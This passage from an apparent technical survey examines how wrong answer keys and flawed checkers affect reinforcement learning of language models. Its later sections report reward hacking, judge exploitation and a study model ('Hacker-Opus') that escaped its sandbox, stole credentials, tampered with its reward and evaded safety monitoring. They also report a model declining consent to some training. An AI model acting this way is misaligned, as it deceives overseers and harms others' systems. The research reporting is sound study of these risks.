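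With a wrong key, these probabilities favour the wrong memory. In the wedding example, the memory with the false date has an expected score of 0.87, and the other seven have about 0.72. Random errors make each score vary by about 0.15, which is as large as this gap, so another memory will often score higher by chance, and the false memory's average advantage falls from +2.65 to roughly +0.8. But the same noise would weaken the advantage of a single correct memory just as much. Over many updates the random errors tend to cancel, while the wrong key keeps favouring the false date.

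With this much noise, asking more questions reduces the effect of each wrong key. With only one wrong key in a set of twenty questions, the false memory's average advantage would be roughly +0.4. But at an error rate of 8%, a set of twenty contains 1.6 wrong keys on average, compared with 0.4 in a set of five.

### What experiments have varied

No published experiment appears to vary the share of wrong answer keys in a reward that averages scores over several generated questions at each step. Shen and colleagues used the same answer keys in every run.

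*Fine-Mem* (2026) describes a similar system that grades the policy on five generated questions after each chunk of text and on further questions at the end. Its developers varied the weight of the chunk questions. Average performance was 0.505 with a weight of 0, 0.546 with 0.5 and 0.497 with 1.0. They attribute the drop at the highest weight to excessive memorisation, and the memories did get longer. Wrong answer keys might also have contributed, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

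The closest evidence comes from rubrics, which also combine several judgments into one reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which negating the rubrics cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics lowered it only gradually. This is consistent with a wrong answer key doing more harm when some rollouts match it than when none do and the question is merely wasted. But negating a rubric is far more drastic than getting one answer in twelve wrong. A direct test would replace different shares of the keys with wrong answers that the policy sometimes gives, while keeping the sessions and questions the same. It could also compare wrong keys spread evenly across sessions with the same number concentrated in a few.

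## How much performance do wrong keys cost in experiments?

Published estimates of how much wrong keys reduce accuracy range from almost nothing to about 12 percentage points. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers use "noise" to mean different things. Some reversed rewards at random during training, while others stored wrong answers as keys, and the two have quite different effects.

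### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

The dispute began with *Spurious Rewards* (2025), in which Shao, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. The model had already been trained on about a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text, and it solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before the experiment. The table shows how much its score rose in 300 steps.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
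|---|---|
| Matching the true key | 29.1 |
| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching an incorrect key | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The team wanted incorrect keys that the model could plausibly produce. They took the model's most common answer to each training problem, kept the problems where that answer differed from the true key, and used the wrong answer as the new key. Every key in this run was therefore supposed to be wrong and active.

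Rewards assigned by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain probably came from abilities the model already had. Results on the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the model, fit this explanation. True keys had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved with incorrect keys. The Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's two open OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse when the reward was random or incorrect. The OLMo2 models made significant gains only with correct keys.

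### Why Qwen improved anyway

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model writing Python more often. Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions contained program code, although the model couldn't run it and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of the problems right when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. With nearly every reward, the share of solutions with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With the coin-toss reward, the share rose more slowly but ended at 95.6%.

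The team then tested whether code was a cause of the improvement. Making Qwen start every solution with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, a gain about 70% as large as the one from random rewards. The same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the team gave the format reward only to solutions without Python, Qwen stopped improving.

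Incorrect keys were a partial exception, since with Python excluded the model gained as much as before on MATH-500 but somewhat less on harder tests. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong keys are close to the right answer, so an output that matches one contains mostly sound reasoning. They also suggest that matching any key requires the model to finish its solution and state an answer, which is useful in itself.

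The gains from random rewards need another explanation, because under GRPO, coin-toss rewards produce advantages that average out to zero. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the upper limit, because it can rise by at most 11%. It can fall by more than 20%, and clipping then blocks further cuts but still allows increases. A rare token can also rise by more than 20%, and clipping then blocks further increases but still allows cuts. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen what the model already does most often, which for this model was writing code. When the team switched clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared. A later version of *Spurious Rewards* makes this clipping bias its main explanation.

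Others think the model remembered the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examined random rewards, reversed rewards and the model's own most common wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite the contamination evidence: given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers involved in recalling such answers. It counts every question the model gets wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so it partly assumes what it sets out to explain.

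Contamination may not fully explain the results either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that doesn't appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and describes random rewards with clipping as mainly changing how varied the model's outputs are. Gupta and Joshi, who consider the question open, also cite evidence that the clipping bias is too small to act as a learning signal and that some models outside the Qwen family improve.

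The size of the effect matters more than its mechanism for judging answer keys. If rewards assigned by coin toss can add 21 points, a large gain over the untrained model is very weak evidence that the keys were good or that bad keys are harmless. A fair test has to compare training on wrong keys with training on correct ones, preferably using problems written after the model was trained.

### Reversing the reward on 40% of questions

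Lv, Xie and colleagues made that comparison with random errors in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, using PPO with four rollouts per problem. For a randomly chosen share of the problems, they reversed the reward of every rollout, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong answers earned 1.

With correct rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With rewards reversed on 40% of the problems, it still reached 72.02%. At 50%, where the reward no longer favours right answers over wrong ones, training failed. Rad and colleagues' model predicts this pattern, since Youden's index J is 0.2 at a reversal rate of 40% and 0 at 50%.

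The rise from 5% makes the result look more impressive than it is, because Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same untrained model on the same test with a different prompt. More than half of the improvement in Lv's experiment therefore probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form. Even so, the two trained models differ by less than four points.

Lv and colleagues believe that a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain useful reasoning, so rewarding it does little damage. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded 40 common phrases, such as "First I need to" and "We know that". The model peaked at 70.21%, then got worse because its solutions became so long that they hit the length limit before reaching an answer. As with Shao's coin toss, the reward seems to have brought out a way of working the model had already learned.

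Not every model had this tolerance. Qwen2.5-3B still learned with 40% of rewards reversed, but more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B was much weaker than the Qwen models even with correct rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when 30% were reversed. J is 0.4 at that rate, so under Rad and colleagues' model, learning should have slowed rather than collapsed.

### Checking the "incorrect" keys

Zhu and Kang went back to the set of incorrect keys that Shao and colleagues had used. They found that 16.4% of these keys were right after all, and removed those in four steps:

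1. GPT-5 Pro, a model from OpenAI, received each problem with its original key and listed all the valid answers.
2. A program compared the supposedly incorrect key with that list.
3. GPT-5 acted as judge on the keys that the program had not matched, to catch right answers written in another form.
4. The researchers read 100 random verdicts, added the judge's mistakes to its instructions and ran it again. They did this twice, and the final sample of 100 contained no errors.

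The judge made no errors in a sample of 100, which puts its error rate below about 3%. GPT-5 Pro's mistakes matter less here than they would in a normal answer key. If it lists a wrong answer as valid, that only removes some incorrect keys from the set. A valid answer it overlooks could still remain in the set unless the judge detects it.

This left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them for three epochs with 16 rollouts per problem, so they used each key for grading 48 times, close to the 40 times in MemBuilder.

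Compared with training on correct keys, training on the wrong keys lowered scores by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, an easier American competition. The model trained on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, and on some tests it did up to 5.6 points worse. In further runs with different shares of wrong keys, the average drop in score over five tests rose steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%. The researchers conclude that no level of error is safe.

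The steady rise is good evidence that wrong keys do harm, but the figure for 10% is less certain. Two of the five tests are AIME exams of only 30 problems each. If all five tests count equally, one AIME problem moves the average by about 0.7 points, so two or three problems could account for a loss of 1.5 points.

The hidden right keys probably do not fully explain Shao's results either. The gap between true and incorrect keys on MATH-500 was 5.0 points in Shao's experiment and 9.0 in Zhu and Kang's. If the loss rises evenly between the reported levels, a set with 16% right keys should still lose about 8 points. Training length may explain some of the difference. Shao's run lasted 300 steps and Zhu and Kang's about 600, and Zhu and Kang's model trained on wrong keys peaked at around step 200 before getting worse.

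### What the wrong keys did to the model

Zhu and Kang also measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The model trained on wrong keys beat the untrained model only when k was 1. With more attempts, it was up to 6.1 points worse. Training made the model more consistent, but the model also lost some right answers that the untrained model occasionally found. The model trained on correct keys solved the most problems at every k.

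Solutions got shorter too. On AIME problems, the model trained on correct keys wrote an average of 1,343 tokens, while the one trained on wrong keys wrote 932. Making 10% of the keys wrong lowered the average by 76 tokens.

The training log contained no sign that the keys were wrong. The average reward was 149% higher with wrong keys than with correct ones, because the wrong keys were answers that the model already tended to give. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model is rewarded for its existing mistakes, becomes more confident in them and explores fewer alternatives.

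This seems to conflict with Rahman and colleagues' finding that most models earned less reward as the share of wrong keys grew. The difference probably comes from the choice of problems. Zhu and Kang drew their set from problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, so the model could match wrong keys more easily than correct ones. Rahman and colleagues used problems of varied difficulty that the model had solved at least once and failed at least once in 16 attempts. On many of those, the right answer would have been more common than any single wrong one.

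Zhu and Kang's set is close to a worst case. Training on other questions can correct a policy most easily when the right answer starts out more probable than the stored wrong one, and in this set the right answer usually did not start out more probable.

Keys that the model would hardly ever produce did even more harm in one run. When Zhu and Kang replaced every key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Such keys are mostly inactive, and Yang and colleagues found inactive keys less harmful than active ones, but their training sets also contained correct keys. When every key is random, the model is rewarded only when its answer happens to match one, and a single match among 16 rollouts gets an advantage of +3.87.

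### Errors that people made

All these wrong keys were artificial. To test natural errors, Zhu and Kang used their 600 audited items from BIRD, whose keys are database queries. In the original set, 62% of the items needed correction.

They trained five open models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original items and on the corrected ones. Two were Qwen3 models from Alibaba, and the others came from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta. All were far larger than the models in most such experiments. Training ran for ten epochs with 16 rollouts per question, so a wrong query could affect 160 gradings.

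All five models did worse with the original items, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The test set also had errors, so Zhu and Kang used a version in which the company Arcwise had corrected 161 of the 498 questions. A model that has learned the annotators' mistakes can score points by repeating them on an uncorrected test.

This is the strongest evidence that wrong keys do harm outside mathematics and in large models. It doesn't show how much harm a low error rate would do, because the 62% error rate here is several times the rate in any of the audits of pairs from strong generators.

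### Whole groups and single rollouts

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reached a more reassuring conclusion with programming problems. In their experiment, mentioned earlier, reversing whole groups of rewards did less damage than reversing single ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python tasks from MBPP, a standard collection, and tested it on 90 others. Each task has three tests, and the reward is the share that the program passes.

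The first version of the paper reported tolerance of noise up to about 15%. The revised version covers more runs and words the claim more carefully. When the team reversed all the results for a random 20% of groups, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the clean run's 89.0%. The score dropped by 2.0 points at 30% and substantially at 40% and above.

These averages have wide margins of error. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and one test problem is worth 1.1 points. Plesner and colleagues say their figures don't establish a general threshold.

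They give a simple reason for the tolerance. Reversing every reward in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At 20%, the average update still points in the right direction with 60% of its original size. At 40%, only 20% is left.

In one variant, which resembles a wrong key in a set of questions such as MemBuilder's, the team reversed the result of a single test for all the rollouts in a group and left the other tests alone. With a 10% chance of reversal per test, the best score was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the clean run. This is encouraging, but the comparison rests on two runs, and the team drew new errors each time a task came up, whereas a stored key would have repeated the same error.

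Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language-model judges, whose errors aren't random. The policy peaked at 87.1% in the one run with a 30-billion-parameter judge. In the one run with a four-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and then declined while the judge's rewards kept rising.

### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main experiments. The losses aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ.

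| Experiment | What was wrong | Model and task | Loss against clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | All keys, though about 16% proved right | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 5.0 points |
| Zhu and Kang | 10% to 100% of keys | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 1.5 to 9.8 points |
| Zhu and Kang | 62% of items, with human errors | Five larger models, database queries | 5.7 to 12.1 points |
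| Lv and colleagues | All rewards on 40% of questions | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 3.8 points |
| Plesner and colleagues | All rewards in 20% of groups | Qwen3-8B, programming | Under 1 point |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of single rollouts | Qwen3-8B, programming | 3.6 points |

The biggest difference is between randomly reversed rewards and wrong keys. When a question comes up repeatedly, correct rewards outweigh occasional random reversals, but a wrong key causes the same error every time.

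In Lv's experiment, the model would have seen each problem at most once, since the charts cover 150 steps with a batch size of 128, or at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems. Reversed problems also reward many unrelated wrong answers. The effects of rewarding these answers probably largely cancel out, while the correctly rewarded problems all favour sound reasoning.

Gupta and Joshi reconcile the studies in a similar way. In their view, the claim that imperfect checking is good enough concerns random reversals, while the finding that noisy data is destructive concerns wrong keys that follow the model's own mistakes.

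However, an error isn't destructive just because it persists. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied programming tests that accept the same wrong programs every time. According to Gupta and Joshi, these tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. A lenient test still accepts every right program, so right programs never earn less than wrong ones. A wrong key, by contrast, rejects the right answer and rewards a mistake.

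The effect of wrong keys also depends on the base model. When Rahman and colleagues used the policy's own wrong answers as keys, most models stayed close to the results of clean training with up to 30% wrong keys. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% wrong keys, while Llama models deteriorated with 50% or more. Qwen models also deteriorated with 50% or more on graph puzzles.

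Rahman and colleagues tested whether earlier training caused the difference by giving a small Llama model 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and then fine-tuning it on worked solutions with full reasoning. This model improved on new problems when trained with 70% wrong keys. The same base model without the extra text didn't, even after fine-tuning on the same solutions. A model that already reasons well in a subject seems to depend less on correct keys, which also fits the gains from random rewards.

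The measured loss can also depend on the length of training. If random errors only delay learning, a short run may show a loss that a longer one would remove, although extra rollouts didn't remove it in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*. With stored errors, longer training can increase the loss, as in Zhu and Kang's run, which got worse after step 200. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which random reversals reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. Restoring clipping, which that study had left out, recovered about six points in a short test.

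### Which experiment is closest to generated keys?

Most generated keys are right, all are fixed before training, and some of the wrong ones match the policy's own errors. Rahman's experiment and Zhu and Kang's mixed sets share these features, so they are a better guide to the effect of generated keys than experiments with reversed rewards. They suggest that error rates near MemBuilder's 8% cause a small loss. One showed a loss of 1.5 points at a 10% error rate, and the other showed little visible difference up to 30%.

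Both experiments used the policy's own wrong answers as keys. A generator's mistakes will often be ones that the policy seldom makes, so its wrong keys should be less harmful than these. On the other hand, a generator can repeat one mistake across many questions, such as counting days incorrectly in the same way, and neither experiment reproduced that. BIRD's errors are natural and may well follow such patterns, but people made them, not a model, and there were far more of them.

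A loss in points on one task also can't be carried over to another. MemBuilder gained only 1.5 to 2.5 points from reinforcement learning, so a loss of 1.5 points would erase most or all of its gain. In Shao's experiment, true keys added 29.1 points on MATH-500, and 1.5 points is about 5% of that. Losing 5% of MemBuilder's gain would mean losing about a tenth of a point. No experiment shows whether MemBuilder's loss would be closer to 1.5 points or to a tenth of a point.

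The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the policies had more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. A model can use theorems from its earlier training to solve a mathematical problem, but questions about a long conversation, such as when a user's sister got married, depend on facts that weren't in that training. Qwen's tolerance of bad rewards in mathematics may therefore poorly predict how it would respond to wrong dates in a memory task.

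## What else can a model learn from a flawed key?

Average accuracy misses much of what a policy learns from a wrong key. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released with the model, describes one case. In training, the model had received a higher reward for answering 48 to a geometry problem whose correct answer was 24 cm². In the transcript, the model repeatedly works out 24 but writes 48. The transcript includes the remark "I keep writing 48 by accident" and, at one point, a suggestion that a demon has possessed the model. The final response derives 24 and then puts 48 in the answer box.

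### A memorised wrong answer

Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems with a wrong label. Its researchers used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it, to look for a cause inside the model. (A feature is a pattern of activity in the network that tends to go with one recognisable concept.) The graph linked the written answer to a "say 48" feature that was active during the problem statement. They also used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's internal activity in words. The oracle's description of one token in the problem included the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

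Both results suggest that a memorised answer was competing with the calculation. They come from a single transcript and from tools that can give misleading results, but the model's behaviour also fits this explanation, because a model that was merely bad at arithmetic wouldn't keep making the same mistake straight after getting the sum right.

GRPO could produce this split between reasoning and answer. Suppose every rollout derives 24, but some then write 48 as the answer and are rewarded for it. The derivation appears in both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts, and the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the updates to the derivation roughly cancel. Writing 48, however, always gets a positive advantage. Sound derivations are also rewarded on many other problems with correct keys, so the policy can keep its reasoning and learn an exception for this one problem. This explanation is an inference,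 and Anthropic may use a different algorithm.

In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of training transcripts. That is about 70% less often than for Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for the older model. Anthropic also corrected its earlier explanation, saying that wrong labels are not always the cause. The model also thrashed over things like variable names in code, where it had probably memorised a common sequence of text. It usually recovered, but occasionally it gave up and returned something like an empty list.

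Anthropic saw no distress of this kind in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and doesn't expect it to arise often outside training. Even in training, thrashing is far rarer than the wrong answers found in most audits of generated pairs, so not seeing it is little evidence that the answer keys are correct. Thrashing probably occurs only when a model has memorised the wrong answer but can still work out the right one, which is unusual. A weaker model would be more likely to simply give the wrong answer.

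Frustration in general is an even less specific sign of a wrong key. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 classes 22% of training episodes as frustrated, up from 18% for Opus 4.7. Its example, a model that keeps reversing a decision about which local addresses a program should recognise, has no obvious connection with a wrong key. Still, Anthropic has sometimes used signs of negative emotion in training to find and fix badly framed tasks.

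The company also treats thrashing as a possible welfare concern because features it associates with panic and frustration were active in some episodes. It is uncertain whether welfare applies to its models. In at least two of three interviews, Opus 4.8 said it would not consent to reinforcement learning on environments known to be broken that might cause distress or change its values.

### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

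The wrong answer of 48 earned a reward on only one problem. A policy gains more from an error in the key if the same behaviour earns a reward on many questions.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* distinguishes random from systematic checker errors. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the output is correct. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the question or another property of the output, as when a checker accepts anything containing a certain word. The rate of random errors stays constant during training because a policy can't learn to cause them, but it can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, so their rate can change greatly.

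Egashira and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested both kinds on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generated the sums, so the team knew every true answer and could add chosen errors to an otherwise perfect checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, drawing four rollouts for each sum. No sum was repeated, so the models couldn't memorise individual answers. The table shows what share of 500 new sums the trained models solved.

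| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo still finished about six points behind. When the checker rejected certain formatting, both policies learned to avoid it and lost almost no performance. When the checker accepted near misses, nearly every rollout soon earned a reward, so the advantages shrank towards zero and learning stalled.

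The two keywords had different effects because each led to different behaviour. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then worked through the sum as usual. Policies rewarded for "python" began writing code, which they couldn't run, and making up its output. For the sum above, one such policy reported −33.054, when the true answer is 79.637. Writing code had raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores in Shao and colleagues' experiments with random rewards, so whether a habit is harmful depends on the model and the task.

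To explain such differences, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (sum of A\*(y) over the outputs y that contain t) / (number of those outputs)

A\*(y) is the advantage that output y would get from a perfect checker. C(t) is positive if outputs that contain the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group. The team then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

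| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | C(t) | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

When phrases accompany good work, they spread and keep the policy mediocre, because using them earns the reward whether or not the policy solves the problem. A common phrase that accompanies poor work ruins the policy, which in the last case just repeated its instructions. A rarer phrase with nearly the same conditional advantage faded, and the policy learned almost normally.

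A trigger's reliability matters too. When "python" earned a reward 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but started to recover after about step 100. When it worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. A likely reason is that a right answer always earned a reward, so once the policy could solve well over half the sums, solving them earned more reward on average than writing the keyword.

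A lower error rate can still do more harm. In another test, the team halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, keeping only those above the true value or only those below it. The checker then accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but the policies, particularly OLMo, ended up worse. The errors probably did more damage because they were all in the same direction. A generator that always counts one day too few could have a similar effect.

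The team deliberately added these simple errors to one kind of sum. Zhang contrasts them with the errors that real test suites already contain. Gupta and Joshi note that in Zhang's own experiment with such a suite, wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 training steps. A trigger, like an inactive wrong key, has no effect if the policy never produces it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so rewarding the word changed nothing.

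### Exploiting the judge

Policies have found similar weaknesses in language-model judges without anyone planting them. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock phrase because the judge accepted it. In another experiment, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly to empty outputs, which the policies settled on within about 170 steps. The other five used the same setup and did not collapse, so whether a policy finds such a weakness depends partly on chance.

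Exploitation can also be gradual. In a study of medical answers, a weak judge graded outputs against a rubric, and the share of newly credited points that the answers didn't deserve grew from 39% to 65% over training. A strong judge showed no such trend. In another study, which planted eight biases in judges, policies exploited six of the eight, after 68 to 478 steps.

In MemBuilder, the policy's text doesn't go straight to the judge, so a stock phrase would have to be retrieved and then repeated by the answering model to have any effect. This should make exploitation harder. But the policy could learn to exploit the answering model, for example through wording that leads it to state a guess as a fact.

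MemBuilder's judge may be more likely to limit the policy's improvement than to make it collapse. It is instructed to accept answers on the same topic as the key, much as the arithmetic checker accepted near misses. If vague answers earn full marks, the reward does little to encourage storing precise facts, except for dates, which must match the key.

### Learning the generator's habits

Egashira and colleagues' definition of systematic errors includes wrong keys, but Gupta and Joshi class wrong keys with the errors that a policy can't exploit. Their classification fits isolated mistakes, since matching one wrong key doesn't help a policy match the next. It fits less well when keys match the policy's own mistakes, because Zhu and Kang's policy earned more reward from those keys than from correct ones. It also doesn't hold when many keys contain the same mistake.

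A generator might sometimes treat "the day before yesterday" as one day back. If it does so in three out of ten such questions, and nothing distinguishes those three from the rest, a policy that counts correctly matches seven keys and a policy that miscounts matches three, so correct counting gets more reward. If the generator miscounts in six out of ten, miscounting gets more reward.

The error rate within each kind of question the policy can recognise therefore matters most, and it can be high even when the overall rate is 8%. If the generator makes mistakes mainly when a count crosses the end of a month, the policy could learn to count correctly in general but copy the generator's mistake at month ends. If the same questions come up repeatedly, it could also memorise individual wrong answers, as Opus 4.6 seems to have done with its geometry problem.

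Date conventions, such as how to interpret "last month", are probably the easiest habits for a model to learn, because a generator can apply them consistently. Learning one doesn't harm users who share the generator's interpretation, but the model will be consistently wrong for those who don't.

Keys that infer too much are riskier. If a user says she has been "back at the clinic all week", for example, the generator might write "nurse" in the key as her job. She could be a receptionist or a patient, so a memory containing only what she said doesn't support this answer, but one that lists her as a nurse earns the point. If many keys contain such guesses, the policy learns to record guesses as facts, and a test written by the same generator would probably reward it for doing so.

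The generator's phrasing can affect training scores even if the judge ignores wording. In MemBuilder, retrieval is more likely to find entries that share the generator's vocabulary. A policy that adopts this vocabulary may score well in training but do worse with users who word their questions differently.

No published experiment appears to have measured these three effects with generated questions about text. There is good evidence for the broader claim that policies adapt to whatever scores them. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker reject every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to misidentify the language. Kumar and colleagues' speech recogniser also learned some of Whisper's errors when trained with GRPO.

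A direct test would use dialogues that were not in the training set and collect the questions for which the generator had stored wrong answers. Researchers could then compare a policy trained on the original keys with one trained on corrected keys. If the policy trained on the original keys matched more of the wrong answers, it would have learned a general habit of the generator's, since it couldn't have memorised those answers.

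Wrong keys also account for a larger share of unrewarded answers as the policy improves. Suppose 8% of keys are wrong, the policy is equally accurate on questions with right and wrong keys, and its own mistakes never match a wrong key. If the policy is right 60% of the time, about 11% of its unrewarded answers are correct. That share rises to 42% at 90% accuracy and 80% at 98%. A policy that was always right would match only 92% of the keys, and it could match the rest only by reproducing the generator's mistakes.

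A policy trained on a generator's keys can still become better at the task than the generator. Writing a question about a session one has just read is easier than keeping a good memory of 48 sessions, so a generator can write correct keys for a task that it does less well itself. But when the generator's key is wrong, training penalises the policy for answering correctly.

### Does exploitation spread to other behaviour?

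A policy that earns rewards by exploiting errors might also become more willing to cheat elsewhere. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's production environments (training tasks with their checkers) that they knew were exploitable. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible proxy for what a real training run might produce if a developer did little to prevent exploitation.

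Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training and then misbehaved more seriously in other tests. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The checkpoint it was trained from never carried out unauthorised attacks.

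Hacker-Opus misbehaved when it had something to gain, but appeared aligned in tests without a clear grader or a chance to earn a high reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or of attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. They warn that its misalignment would be very hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests.

The result is consistent with earlier work. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, follows up a 2025 Anthropic study. That study found that models trained to the point of exploiting coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tasks. Presenting the exploits as acceptable during training prevented the misbehavior from spreading, even though the model still learned to use the exploits.

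Such a spread is less likely with accidental wrong keys than in these settings. The exploitable environments rewarded a general strategy of finding out what the grader accepts and producing it by any available means. MemBuilder's policy never receives the keys, can't change them and has no direct way to tell which are wrong. If a policy answers 2 hours to the question about the train and the key agrees, it has probably made a mistake rather than cheated, and the reward reinforces a faulty method of subtraction. The effect of presenting exploits as acceptable also suggests that undeserved reward alone doesn't cause the spread, and that it depends on whether the model treats its behavior as cheating. No published experiment appears to have tested this for wrong keys.

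The difference becomes less clear if a policy starts to reason about its grader. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it acts on what it believes its grader rewards. It reports that training checkpoints of several leading models reason about what the grader rewards without special prompting. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 tended to reason about grading, with only modest effects on its behaviour. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that awareness of the grader increased during training and was lower in deployment.

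Wrong keys give a policy an incentive to reason this way, because predicting the generator's mistakes can earn more reward than always giving the right answer. This might lead to something like Hacker-Opus's behaviour, but that is speculation. In the geometry problem, at least, the model seems to have recalled an answer rather than tried to please a grader, since the "say 48" feature was active while it read the problem and it kept trying to correct itself.

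A policy can also learn exploitation from the examples it copies. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 1.2% of the SFT examples contained cheating. Two of the six models trained on them began to exploit their tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four exploited the tests little or not at all. Developers who first train a policy to copy a stronger model, as MemBuilder's team did, could therefore pass on that model's cheating even if every answer key were correct.

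In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic writes that exploitation in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance. The company has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour.

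## Which checks find bad pairs before training?

Each check that developers can run on question-answer pairs before training finds only certain faults and also rejects some good pairs. For example, searching for a supporting passage can reveal an invented detail, but it won't show that a question has a second right answer.

### What one filter leaves behind

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 pairs, and 80 have wrong answer keys. One check catches 80% of the wrong keys but also rejects 10% of the good pairs. The table compares it with a second check that catches only 40% of the wrong keys because it tends to make the same mistakes as the generator, such as miscounting days.

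| | Catches 80% of wrong keys | Catches 40% of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys removed | 64 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Good pairs removed | 92 of 920 | 92 of 920 |
| Share of the set discarded | 15.6% | 12.4% |
| Wrong keys among the discarded pairs | 41% | 26% |
| Wrong keys among the remaining pairs | 1.9% | 5.5% |

The better check cuts the error rate from 8% to 1.9%, although most of the pairs it discards are good. The weaker one cuts the error rate by less than a third. Both discard a similar share of the pairs, so a developer can't easily tell from the rejection rate which check is better.

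Replacing the discarded pairs is cheap. To have 12,000 pairs left after the better check, MemBuilder would have needed about 14,200, which would have cost about $13 more. Running the check usually costs more than that.

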